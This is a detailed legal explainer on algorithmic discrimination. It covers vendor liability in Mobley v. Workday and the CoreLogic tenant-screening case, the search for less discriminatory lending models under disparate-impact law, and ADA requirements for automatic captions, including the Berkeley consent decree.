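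Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are traditional employer functions. Workday's website advertised that its product could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". That claim and the rejections that arrived in the middle of the night made it plausible that employers had delegated part of the decision to the software. Lin refused to treat software differently from a person reading résumés, because neither the statutes nor the earlier cases did so. Courts had looked at the function the employer delegated, not how the agent performed it. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that paid women less.

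At the hearing, Workday argued that the word "agent" only makes employers answerable for what their agents do, and that any other reading would make the separate category of "employment agency" redundant. Lin ruled that Workday had raised this argument too late, but answered it anyway. An employment agency finds workers for an employer, while an agent carries out the employer's own functions, so each term covers conduct that the other does not. Workday also relied on a 1993 decision in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to hold individual supervisors liable. That court reasoned that Congress wanted to spare small entities with limited resources, and that employers already control their supervisors. Neither reason applies to a large software company whose customers do not control its algorithms.

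Lin then asked Workday's lawyer about a vendor that knows its tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college but doesn't tell the employers that buy it. The lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know about the filter to be liable for intentional discrimination. So without agent liability, apparently nobody would be liable for it in that case. Workday suggested leaving the problem to Congress, but Lin saw "no need to wait for a legislative fix" because Congress had already included agents in the definition of employer.

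The order also limits the theory to products that take part in choosing whom to hire. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, and neither is the provider of the email account that sends the rejections. Lin also ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had found the jobs himself, often on sites such as LinkedIn, and had not plausibly alleged that Workday recruited candidates for employers. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination as well, because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them, but left Mobley free to ask to restore those claims if evidence of intent emerged.

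The evidence of unequal effects was thin, because Mobley had only his own rejections and no selection rates for any group. Lin likened the rejections to one employer turning down more than 100 qualified applicants like him, and found the inference of bias plausible. The plaintiffs say that Workday's recruiting system handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. By a rough calculation, if every application independently had that chance, 100 in a row would fail about once in 2,700 tries. But one person's applications are not independent, since any weakness in Mobley's résumé would have affected all of them. The calculation also doesn't compare him with white or younger applicants with similar résumés. His rejections were enough to begin a case but would be weak evidence at trial.

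### Which applicants can sue

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley's age claim go forward as a collective action, which other people can join by opting in. The standard at this stage was low. Mobley had to show that the applicants had faced a common policy, and Lin accepted the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen" them as that policy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants assessed by HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday objected that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and Lin left that question for later.

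The collective excludes applicants whom an employer screened only on criteria it chose itself. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, an article for employers in New Zealand, describes this as the spreadsheet example applied to real applicants. Someone rejected because an employer set a filter for five years' experience cannot join, but someone whom Workday's model rated a poor match can. Applicants usually cannot tell which happened to them, so Workday had to identify the customers that switched on the HiredScore features.

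The age claim depends on whether the ADEA's effects clause protects applicants, which is disputed. Its wording favors them because it covers practices that deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. The two appeals courts that have ruled against applicants cover Illinois, Florida and four other states, so their rulings do not bind a court in San Francisco. Lin sided with applicants in a 2024 footnote and again on March 6, 2026, after AARP's charitable arm filed a brief supporting them. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, described the order's practical effect as "not much, carry on". Workday asked to appeal at once, but Lin refused in July 2026 because a mid-case appeal would not move the case forward, according to *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Law360's list of news reports on the suit. The Ninth Circuit may therefore not consider the question until the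 case ends. If it then rejects Lin's reading, the age collective will lose its legal basis.

Since November 2025, three more named plaintiffs, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe, have joined the case, and the plaintiffs have added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's civil rights law. In March 2026 Lin dismissed the California claims because the complaint did not connect the alleged discrimination to the state. The plaintiffs then alleged that Workday designs, trains and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22 Lin let the California claims proceed.

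Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that in the June ruling Lin rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable as an agent under California law only if its customers were liable too. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. Workday also objected that the state's law should not protect applicants who live elsewhere. Lin answered that California law covers conduct inside California wherever the applicant lives. At an earlier hearing, the judge called Workday's position "odd" because it would seem to subject the company to the laws of all 50 states. If the ruling stands, a screening company based in California could face claims under that state's law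 from applicants across the country.

The June ruling also allowed Hughes to pursue a disability claim based on proxies, even though no employer had asked about Hughes's health. Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns in a work history that suggest treatment and recovery. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's tools use such patterns and that the patterns led to Hughes's rejections. The plaintiffs had also added Rowe's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a theory that Workday is liable as an ordinary employer because it screens its own applicants with the same tools. Lin removed both because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add them.

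### Who holds the evidence

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs two kinds of evidence, including data from Workday's tests of its software for bias. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain her reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it, the tests were done to get legal advice and not for business, and the company had not given the results to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising the tests in an "AI Fact Sheet", but Beeler ruled that mentioning the tests outside the lawsuit was not enough to lose it.

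The plaintiffs also asked for the applicant data held in Workday's system, which would let them compare selection rates directly. Beeler refused because Workday's standard contract says the data belongs to the customer, so Workday did not control it. Lin asked for a second look at whether Workday nevertheless possessed the data, since it was stored on Workday's own servers. In July 2026 the court decided it did not, because the records are in separate, password-protected accounts that the contract bars Workday from opening freely.

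The plaintiffs therefore have to ask the employers, and some subpoenaed employers told them to go to Workday instead. The court did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it made to the EEOC and its records for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the Labor Department office that oversees federal contractors. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these records could show whether it knew about unequal results, but they cover only one employer among thousands.

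The privilege ruling does not stop the plaintiffs' expert from testing the software independently, but the expert needs applicants' data to do that well. The ruling also supports the advice that employers run bias tests through their lawyers. A company generally can't rely on privileged results in court while withholding them from the other side, so Workday may be unable to use a favorable test in its own defense. Strydom points out that employers can't count on a vendor's testing to defend their own decisions either. *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026), which the law firm CDF Labor Law wrote for employers, advises them to negotiate for access to their scoring data and any bias tests before signing with a vendor.

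The plaintiffs' lawyers caused some of their clients' difficulties. In January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel". They had gone months without reading, or even downloading, whole sets of documents that Workday had produced. The case relies on private lawyers to do work that a federal agency with investigators and subpoena power might otherwise do, against a large company with a strong defense.

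### Workday's defense

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Members of a class generally don't have to opt in. On November 10 Workday opposed the request, and it also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes the two filings. Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions at issue, and makes these points:

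- The classes would take in millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. Recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could only judge whether Workday acted as an agent job by job.
- The three features at issue are Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. Two different companies built them and trained them on different data, and each customer chose which to use and how to configure them.
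- For most of the people who joined the age collective, there is no evidence that Workday's AI ever assessed them.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not record it, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not.

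The last point weakens the original argument from Mobley's rejections. If employers that never used the AI also rejected these applicants, the rejections alone do not implicate it. But most applications fail everywhere, so even if employers that use the AI and employers that don't both reject people, they may not reject older or Black applicants at the same rate. Comparing the rates would require applicant data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get. They lack age data for the same reason, although employers often have a graduation year or first job from which an expert could estimate age.

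The argument about separate decisions affects proof as well as procedure. If Lin decides that the applicants cannot sue as a group, each would probably have to prove the effect from the records of a few employers, which may be too few to show a gap that pooled data would reveal. Workday has a stronger argument that its three features are separate products. A plaintiff has to identify a particular practice, and a gap in one model's ratings is weak evidence of a gap in those of another model built by a different company. Lin could certify a narrower class for a single feature. The hearing on both requests is scheduled for March 9, 2027.

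### When the landlord writes the criteria

In housing, liability depends less on who the defendant is than on what it did. Title VII applies to a list of covered parties, while the Fair Housing Act's main clause forbids making housing unavailable for a prohibited reason and does not limit that ban to landlords. A screening company can therefore be liable if its own conduct makes the housing unavailable, even if it is no one's agent.

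*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* shows how hard that can be to prove. Carmen Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him severely disabled. The company that managed the building refused in 2016 because CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic product that searches criminal records, had flagged him for a shoplifting charge that had not led to a conviction. Arroyo and the Center sued CoreLogic, arguing among other things that screening out people with criminal records had an unequal effect on Black and Latino applicants. In 2019 Judge Vanessa Bryant allowed the housing claims to proceed, but after a trial she ruled in July 2023 that CoreLogic had not itself denied anyone housing or made it unavailable. The management company had chosen which kinds of offense to flag and how far back to look, and had made the final decision. The plaintiffs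 appealed to the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind trial judges only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont.

The result can largely be reconciled with *Mobley* because CrimSAFE filtered applicants by the landlord's rules, while Candidate Skills Match, as the plaintiffs describe it, makes its own assessment of an applicant. The score in *Louis v. SafeRent* was closer to Candidate Skills Match, since the company set the weights itself. But CrimSAFE still decided which category each old record belonged in, and an error there could lead to someone being denied a home even if the landlord's rules were reasonable. Many products combine a vendor's score with a customer's cutoff.

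### How the liability divides

The employer or landlord that uses the model remains liable. The Supreme Court said in 1978 that an employer cannot avoid Title VII by delegating a discriminatory program to another company. Not knowing how the model worked is no defense in a disparate-impact case. An employer that cannot get the vendor's tests may also struggle to prove, as it must, that the model predicts job performance.

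Under Lin's reasoning, the vendor is also liable when its model takes part in the decision, but not when the model only carries out the customer's instructions. The theory comes from a trial court, so other judges are free to reject it. Title VII covers an employer's agent only if the employer has at least 15 employees, so an applicant rejected by the same model at a ten-person firm would have no Title VII claim against the firm or the vendor.

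The liability of the company that built the underlying model is the least certain. Suppose a vendor sends résumés to a general-purpose language model that it licenses from an AI developer and passes the model's ranking to employers. The model has a far larger role in the decision than a spreadsheet does, but the employers have delegated nothing to the developer and may not know its name. Lin's test depends on the employer having delegated a function, so the developer could argue that it is nobody's agent. An applicant would have to argue that the vendor delegated the work to the developer on the employer's behalf, a theory *Mobley* does not address.

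Even when the law covers both the vendor and the employer, applicants who sue only one of them may lose their claim. An unequal effect may come from the vendor's training data, from the employer's cutoff, or only from the two together. In *Mobley*, Judge Lin has left open whether the employers' preferences or Workday's algorithms caused any disparity. If a court finds that the employers caused it, applicants who sued only Workday would have to start again. Title VII generally gives them at most 300 days from a rejection to file a charge with the EEOC, and many of the rejections in the case are already years old.

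## When must a firm replace its model with a less discriminatory one?

Once a plaintiff proves that a model has an unequal effect, the outcome depends on whether the firm can justify the model and whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Alternatives matter much more for AI than they did for diploma requirements, because a firm that trains a model could have trained thousands of others on the same data.

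### What the model has to predict

Title VII's business necessity test has counterparts in housing and credit. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote that a housing practice must be "necessary to achieve" a substantial, legitimate interest, and the test in the federal credit rules was whether a practice "meets a legitimate business need". In each setting, a firm that relies on a model usually has to show predictive validity, meaning that people with better scores go on to do better at something the firm legitimately cares about.

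Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B, and can fund 500 loans. Of these applicants, 540 from group A and 320 from group B would repay, and the other 140 would default. Approving 500 people at random would lead to about 70 defaults. The lender's Model 1 approves 500 people, of whom 30 default, so it predicts repayment much better than chance.

A real lender would not know about all 140, because rejected applicants never get the chance to repay. It has to test its model on past borrowers, and a judge has to decide whether those borrowers resemble current applicants.

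The defense can also fail because of the outcome the firm chose to predict. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended its employment tests with a study that compared workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Supreme Court rejected the study partly because nobody could tell what criteria the supervisors had used. The workers studied were also experienced and white, while the applicants who took the tests were younger, inexperienced and often nonwhite. An employer that trains a résumé model on its recruiters' past choices has a similar problem. The model may accurately predict whom the recruiters would have picked, but that is weak evidence of who does the job well. The Office of Legal Counsel's looser reading of business necessity would excuse many such weaknesses.

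Lenders have less choice about what their models predict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology company, reports that creditworthiness is the only business objective courts have accepted as a justification for lending disparities. A lender would therefore struggle to defend a model that predicts which customers will tolerate a high interest rate.

A model's valid predictions do not justify every disparity it produces. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how US lenders test for discrimination for *The Fair Lending Model*. One lawyer's institution compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the model low-risk if it did not make the disparities worse. Past default rates may explain a model's unequal effect, but another model might predict defaults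 equally well with a smaller disparity.

### Many models, nearly the same accuracy

Suppose the lender could also have used Model 2.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A applicants approved | 330 of 600 (55.0%) | 310 of 600 (51.7%) |
| B applicants approved | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Defaults among the 500 approved | 30 (6.0%) | 31 (6.2%) |

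Model 1 fails the four-fifths rule and Model 2 passes it easily, at a cost of one extra default.

Many models can often predict an outcome about equally well and still treat individuals and groups differently, which is called model multiplicity. A model that classifies ten people and gets eight right could be wrong about any of 45 different pairs of people. One such model might misclassify two women, and another might misclassify one woman and one man. These differences come from ordinary choices in development, such as which inputs to include, how to fill in missing data, or which random sample of past borrowers to train on.

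Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists. They do not claim that the improvement will be large. When a model makes few mistakes, there are few errors to redistribute between them.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, worked out how accurate a model can be before closing its gap in approval rates must make it less accurate. They scored a model by the share of good borrowers it approves minus the share of bad borrowers it approves, with the second share weighted by its cost to the lender. With equal weights, a perfect model scores 1. In the example it would approve 90% of A applicants and 80% of B applicants, a ten-point gap. The lender could close that gap by rejecting 60 of the 860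 good borrowers, all from group A, which would lower the score to 0.93. Approving 40 of the 140 bad borrowers, all from group B, would also close it but would lower the score to 0.71. So for any model that scores 0.93 or less, some set of decisions scores at least as well and has no gap. Model 1 approves 55% of the good borrowers and 21% of the bad ones, so it scores only 0.33.

The calculation shows that a fairer model is mathematically possible, but it assumes that someone knows in advance who would repay. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with real data may be unable to build the gap-free model.

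### Is Model 2 "equally effective"?

Whether the lender must accept the extra defaults depends on how closely an alternative must match the original's performance, which courts and agencies have never settled. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court required an alternative to be equally effective and counted its cost against it. In 1991 Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision, but the law was unclear then too.

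Black and colleagues collected the wordings courts and agencies have used since. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025), which compares discrimination law with consumer protection law, lists the rules lenders apply in practice.

| Standard | Who has used it | Does Model 2 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| "Equally effective" or "equally valid" | Some courts in employment cases; some federal guidance for bank examiners | No, if one default counts; yes, if the test allows for chance |
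| "Approximately equally effective" | Other guidance for bank examiners | Almost certainly |
| "Comparably effective" | EEOC, 2023 | Almost certainly |
| Serves the same purpose with less discriminatory effect | Other guidance for bank examiners | Yes |
| No "materially greater costs" | HUD, 2020 | Probably |
| Some added cost is acceptable | HUD, 2023 | Yes |
| No loss of performance at all | Some lenders | No |
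| Within one or two percentage points | Some lenders | Yes, defaults rise by 0.2 points |
| Within the current model's margin of error | Some lenders | Yes |
| Better than the firm's previous model | Some lenders | Depends on the previous model |

Model 2 fails only under the strictest readings, but some lenders apply them. Black and colleagues heard of modelers who rejected any alternative scoring below 0.5 on a measure of predictive power, even one at 0.49. Some of the specialists they interviewed found this inconsistent, because a lender may let a model in use lose 2.5% or 5% of its performance before retraining it, yet refuse a smaller loss that would narrow a racial gap.

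The margin-of-error rule looks more reasonable, but its result depends on the size of the lender. At a 6% default rate, the number of defaults among 500 loans would vary by chance between about 20 and 40, so Model 2's 31 defaults can't be distinguished from Model 1's 30. A lender a thousand times larger would see 30,000 defaults with Model 1 and 31,000 with Model 2, with a margin of error of only about plus or minus 330. The rule would let the large lender reject Model 2 but require the small lender to accept it, although the effect on applicants is proportionally the same.

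A fixed limit on lost accuracy also ignores how much the gap shrinks. Gillis and colleagues trained between 250 and 464 models on each of three public datasets and checked which ones would pass under limits of up to two points of lost accuracy. On census data, a one-point limit allowed a model that cut the gap by only 0.75 points. On German credit data, even the two-point limit excluded models that nearly eliminated the gap between men and women but lost 4.5 points of accuracy. A cost-benefit test like the one in consumer protection law could accept such models.

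Cost also matters, though courts have not settled how much. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court held that avoiding some extra administrative expense does not justify a discriminatory practice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further in cases against the lending arms of Honda and Toyota, pointing to alternative pricing policies that would have reduced the companies' interest revenue. Other courts have rejected very costly alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. If each default costs the lender $5,000, Model 2 costs an extra $10 per loan, which a judge could reasonably regard as minor.

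### How a search works

A firm that wants to find its own Model 2 before anyone sues can proceed as follows.

1. It decides what the model should predict and sets a performance floor, such as no more than 32 defaults per 500 loans. Setting the floor first stops anyone from raising it later to exclude an inconvenient alternative.
2. It trains variants, changing the inputs, the settings or the random sample of training data.
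3. It discards variants below the floor and measures each group's approval rate under the rest, using data that played no part in training.
4. It picks the variant with the smallest gap and tests it again on fresh data, because the best result among many is partly luck.
5. It stops when another variant is unlikely to help much, and records what it tried and why it stopped.

Laufer and colleagues tried a simple search for a less discriminatory model using census income data. They retrained the same kind of model up to 100 times on random samples and kept the one with the smallest gap. On new data, the gap fell on average, with no loss of performance. But the more models they trained, the less often the one they chose was the best on the new data.

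Few lenders search this widely. Most of the interviewees who described a search to Black and colleagues relied on "drop-one" analysis, in which the firm removes one input at a time and retrains the model. Several engineers considered the method outdated for complex models, in which the remaining inputs can often reconstruct the missing one. A few firms trained thousands of candidates and chose the fairest one that performed within 1% or 2% of the best. The business side made the final decision and could keep the original model and accept the legal risk.

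The best-documented search for a less discriminatory model in a real company involved Upstart, which uses machine learning and unconventional data to assess borrowers. Black and colleagues describe how Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates than white applicants. It then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the settings, and found several alternatives with smaller gaps whose performance was within the margin of error of Upstart's own measure. Upstart rejected the monitor's approach, saying that it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". Nearly two years of cooperation ended in an impasse over what counts as equal performance, and Upstart had replaced the model in the meantime.

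### When to stop

Lenders object that the search for a less discriminatory model could go on forever, since another attempt might always find a better one. In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule for firms that repeatedly retrain the same kind of model. The firm compares the cost of training one more model with the expected reduction in disparity.

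The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best one so far, multiplied by the average improvement when it does. The firm doesn't know either number, but it can put a ceiling on both. After *t* models, with 95% confidence, the chance is at most 1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1)), which is about 11% after 60 models and 7% after 100. The improvement cannot exceed the current gap, because no gap can fall below zero. Model 2 has a gap of 4.2 percentage points, so if it is the best of 100 models, the next one should narrow the gap by at most 0.31 points on average. The ceiling remains valid if the firm checks it after every model, so the firm can decide as it goes how many to train.

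Suppose that training a model costs $100 and the firm values each point off the gap at $1,000. Another model is worth training only if it is expected to narrow the gap by at least 0.1 points. If nothing beats Model 2, the firm stops under the rule after about 370 models. By then it has spent $37,000 trying to narrow a gap that it values at about $4,200. The rule requires such a long search because it relies on almost no assumptions about how models vary.

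The caution costs little when models are cheap to train. Hays and colleagues tested the rule with three common model types on public data about income, employment and mortgages, training about 4 million models for an estimated $165 in total. Models of the same type often differed by about 20 points in approval gap but usually by less than 5 points in accuracy. After about 60 models, each additional one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a point. Following the rule typically meant training tens of models too many, and more than that on the mortgage data.

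These results probably overstate what a large bank would gain. The experiments used samples of 3,000 people, while banks often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, which leaves less random variation between models. The rule also covers only the kind of variation the firm chose to search, so a firm could satisfy it without questioning a doubtful input. The firm also decides how much a smaller gap is worth. If it sets that value near zero, it can stop searching almost immediately, although Hays and colleagues show how an outsider could estimate the value from when the firm stopped.

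### Who has to look

Under Title VII the plaintiff must show an alternative, but this has not always been clear. *Lorillard* required the employer to prove that no acceptable alternative existed, and several other appeals courts agreed. *Albemarle* then said workers should show the alternative, though the federal guidelines of 1978 still told employers to look for alternatives when they validated a test. Congress largely adopted *Albemarle*'s scheme in 1991, but in a 2006 case over a strength test for factory jobs, an appeals court again treated alternatives as part of the employer's burden. In 2013 HUD put the burden on the plaintiff so that neither side would have to prove a negative.

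Black and colleagues argue that, because of multiplicity, firms should have to search for less discriminatory models. If an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, a firm can hardly call its own model necessary unless it has made a reasonable search. The firm has the data and already trains and compares many models to find the most accurate one, so checking their effects on groups adds little work. A plaintiff would have to rebuild that process from outside. The plaintiff must also show that the employer refused to adopt the alternative, so an employer that never looked for one can argue that it never refused. Under their proposal, a firm that made no search would lose at the second step, where it must show that its model is necessary. If the firm did search, the plaintiff could still offer an alternative it overlooked at the third step.

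One objection is that searching for the best model is too hard. Laufer and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, a class of problems for which nobody has an efficient general method. They also proved that a firm with full information could efficiently get as close to the best model as it liked. If the law ignores trivial improvements, a firm can therefore protect itself.

If the search is left to the plaintiff, it is done with hindsight, because by the time of a lawsuit the plaintiff may have data on the people the firm actually accepted and rejected. Laufer and colleagues describe a rule that approves everyone who repaid in the firm's old data and everyone in the new data. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no gap between groups on the new data, but it is useless for the next applicant. A complex model can overfit in the same way less visibly. They conclude that a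 judge must ask whether an alternative would reasonably hold up on future applicants, and should be wary of one much more complicated than the original. They would judge past liability by the data the firm had when it built the model, since the firm could not have known which of two apparently equal models would later show a smaller gap. An order about future conduct could use all the data. Judging past liability this way also favors a duty to search beforehand, because the record of the search would show what the firm knew.

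Until courts impose such a duty, plaintiffs need a cheaper way to show that a fairer, equally accurate model exists. Cen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require building that model. The plaintiff trains small models with different balances between accuracy and equal selection rates, then plots the best accuracy achieved at each gap in selection rates. A formula predicts where that curve would lie for a model as large as the defendant's. If the defendant's model lies far from the predicted curve, it could have been fairer without being less accurate. The formula has seven unknown numbers, so as few as seven small models might suffice. The plaintiff would also need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the defendant's model and its training set.

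The evidence for the method is still limited. Cen and colleagues tested it on 10,000 artificial records with 20 numerical inputs, and trained hundreds of models instead of seven. The predicted curves matched the real ones well, but several different sets of constants fit about equally well, and a defendant's expert could challenge the method on that basis. A judge may also insist on a working alternative model. Even then, the curve could support a request for the defendant's data, which the plaintiffs in *Mobley* have struggled to get.

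### Using race to reduce a racial gap

Many firms fear that using race data to shrink a racial gap, not just measure it, would itself be disparate treatment. Whether they are right depends on where race enters the process.

If the finished model takes race as an input, two applicants who differ only in race can get different scores, which is disparate treatment on almost any view. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* audits a lender and shows that banning such inputs can make a model less accurate. The company earned less on loans to Black borrowers than on loans to others, and less on loans to men than to women, which suggests that its model misjudged these groups' risk. Adding race and gender would have corrected the model but broken fair lending law. The corrected model would probably have charged Black borrowers more, so considering race does not always help the disadvantaged group.

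In hiring, Title VII's ban on separate pass marks for different groups also rules out some popular computer science techniques, including one that Gillis and colleagues used to generate some of their models. An alternative model that depends on such a technique would not help a plaintiff suing an employer.

The hardest cases fall between these and simple testing. A developer can use race during training, for example by penalizing the model whenever approval rates differ between racial groups, and then deploy a model that never receives anyone's race. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) observes that computer scientists often oversimplify the law by equating disparate treatment with any use of a protected trait. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that using race to decide which other factors belong in a model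 is not necessarily disparate treatment. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) builds on her argument, reasoning that if race causes a group's higher risk scores, the unadjusted model already treats people differently by race, so correcting it should not count as discrimination. This extension is harder to reconcile with current doctrine, which treats an unequal result without intent as disparate impact.

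The safest way to use race is to choose among finished models. Black and colleagues defend this practice against objections based on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious college admissions. That case concerned the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which does not bind private firms directly, and a system in which race could determine whether an individual applicant was admitted. A lender that chooses Model 2 over Model 1 looks only at group totals, and neither model treats anyone differently because of race. Black and colleagues concede that training a model to equalize approval rates is legally riskier.

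Lenders have often been more cautious than this. At many of the firms that Black and colleagues studied, only a separate compliance team could see demographic data. One engineer said developers were told to change a model but couldn't see the analysis, so they didn't know what to fix. Another firm let developers run an automatic bias estimate but limited how often, fearing they would work out applicants' race by trial and error. Other firms let race data guide the choice among trained models, and one engineer's legal department readily approved that method.

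Timing also affects the risk. Model 2 approves 20 fewer A applicants than Model 1. If the lender chooses Model 2 before scoring anyone, none of those 20 loses a loan already promised. If it first runs Model 1 on real applicants and then discards the results because of their racial pattern, its position is closer to the city's in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for that reason.

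## What do equal access and effective communication require of AI captions, translation and interviews?

A lender can shrink a racial gap by choosing a different model, but improving a group's average does not satisfy an access duty, which is owed to each person. A deaf man who cannot follow his court hearing has a claim even if the captions work for every other deaf person. He avoids most of the problems of proof facing the plaintiffs in *Mobley*, but he has to show what went wrong in a particular exchange, and a court order in his favor may help nobody else.

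Six federal rules matter most here. Two have changed since 2025.

| Rule | Who must comply | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ADA effective-communication rule (28 CFR 35.160) | State and local governments | In force |
| ADA auxiliary-aids rule (28 CFR 36.303) | Businesses open to the public | In force |
| ADA accommodation and testing provisions (in the statute) | Employers with 15 or more employees | In force |
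| ADA web rule (2024) | State and local governments | In force, but with compliance dates moved to 2027 and 2028 |
| Title VI duty to people with limited English | Recipients of federal money | Reduced to intentional discrimination under the statute; several departments have repealed their rules on effects |
| Section 1557 language rule (45 CFR 92.201) | Federally funded health programs | In force as of July 2026 |

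### Who chooses the aid

The Justice Department's effective-communication rule requires a public body to supply the "auxiliary aids and services" a disabled person needs, such as an interpreter, captions, Braille or a document that works with a screen reader. The right aid depends on how the person communicates, the context, and the length and complexity of the exchange, according to the text in Corada's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in State and Local Government Services*. A written note may be enough to tell a deaf resident which window issues parking permits, but not for a two-hour custody hearing.

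The body must also give "primary consideration" to the aid the person asks for. The Justice Department explained in 1991 guidance, reprinted by Corada, that a public body must honor the request unless it can show that another effective means exists or that it has a defense. Suppose a deaf resident asks a city for a human captioner at a zoning hearing and the city offers automatic captions. Unless it has a defense, the city may insist on the software only if it can show that the software works for this resident at this kind of hearing. That would be hard to show if the city has never tested the software with people interrupting each other.

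The person's choice carries less weight with private businesses and employers. A private business should consult the customer, but it makes the final decision as long as the aid works, according to the ADA National Network's *Effective Communication* (2014). An employer may choose among effective accommodations. Health providers that take federal money, however, must give primary consideration to the patient's request even if they are private, according to HRSA, the federal agency that funds community clinics.

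A provider need not supply an aid that would fundamentally alter its service or impose an undue burden, which for a business means significant difficulty or expense. In a public body, the head or a designee must consider all available resources, decide whether either defense applies, and write down the reasons. A body that proves an undue burden must still offer another effective aid if one exists.

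AI narrows the burden defense in disabled people's favor. A university could once argue that captioning its whole archive would cost too much. If an employee can now correct a software-generated draft much faster than captioning by hand, the university can make that argument about fewer recordings.

### Automatic captions at Berkeley

In April 2014 the National Association of the Deaf complained to the Justice Department about the University of California, Berkeley's free online lectures and courses. Many were on YouTube, whose speech recognition software can add captions automatically. In 2016 the department reported on more than 500 of the university's YouTube videos. People had written the captions for about 12% of them. The rest had no captions, or had automatic ones that were often inaccurate or incomplete. In 2021 more than 20,000 of the university's roughly 25,000 videos still had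 no captions or only automatic ones.

The Department of Justice's *Complaint Pursuant to the Americans with Disabilities Act* (2022) explained why the automatic captions were not good enough. They had no punctuation, so viewers saw an unbroken string of words. They did not identify speakers, which made a panel discussion hard to follow. They also contained mistakes that Berkeley could have corrected but did not. The legal test would be the same today, but speech recognition software now often adds punctuation and can label speakers, so a similar complaint would have to rely more on the mistakes.

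Berkeley disagreed with the findings, and no judge ruled on them. The parties agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Under the Department of Justice's *Consent Decree Between the United States and the Regents* (2022), Berkeley had nine months to make new recordings meet the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), an international technical standard, and had three years to fix most older ones. Videos on YouTube and similar platforms that were more than two years old and had fewer than 750 views were exempt unless somebody asked for them. Berkeley then had 14 days to deal with the request, or 28 if it needed more time.

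These limits reflect the cost of fixing a large archive. Captioning 20,000 hour-long videos at $1.50 a minute would cost $1.8 million. Berkeley had announced in 2017, after the department's findings, that it would restrict public access to more than 20,000 recordings, which avoided the cost of captioning them but left hearing people worse off without helping deaf people. The decree addressed this by requiring Berkeley to try in good faith to fix a recording, rather than remove it, when someone reported a barrier.

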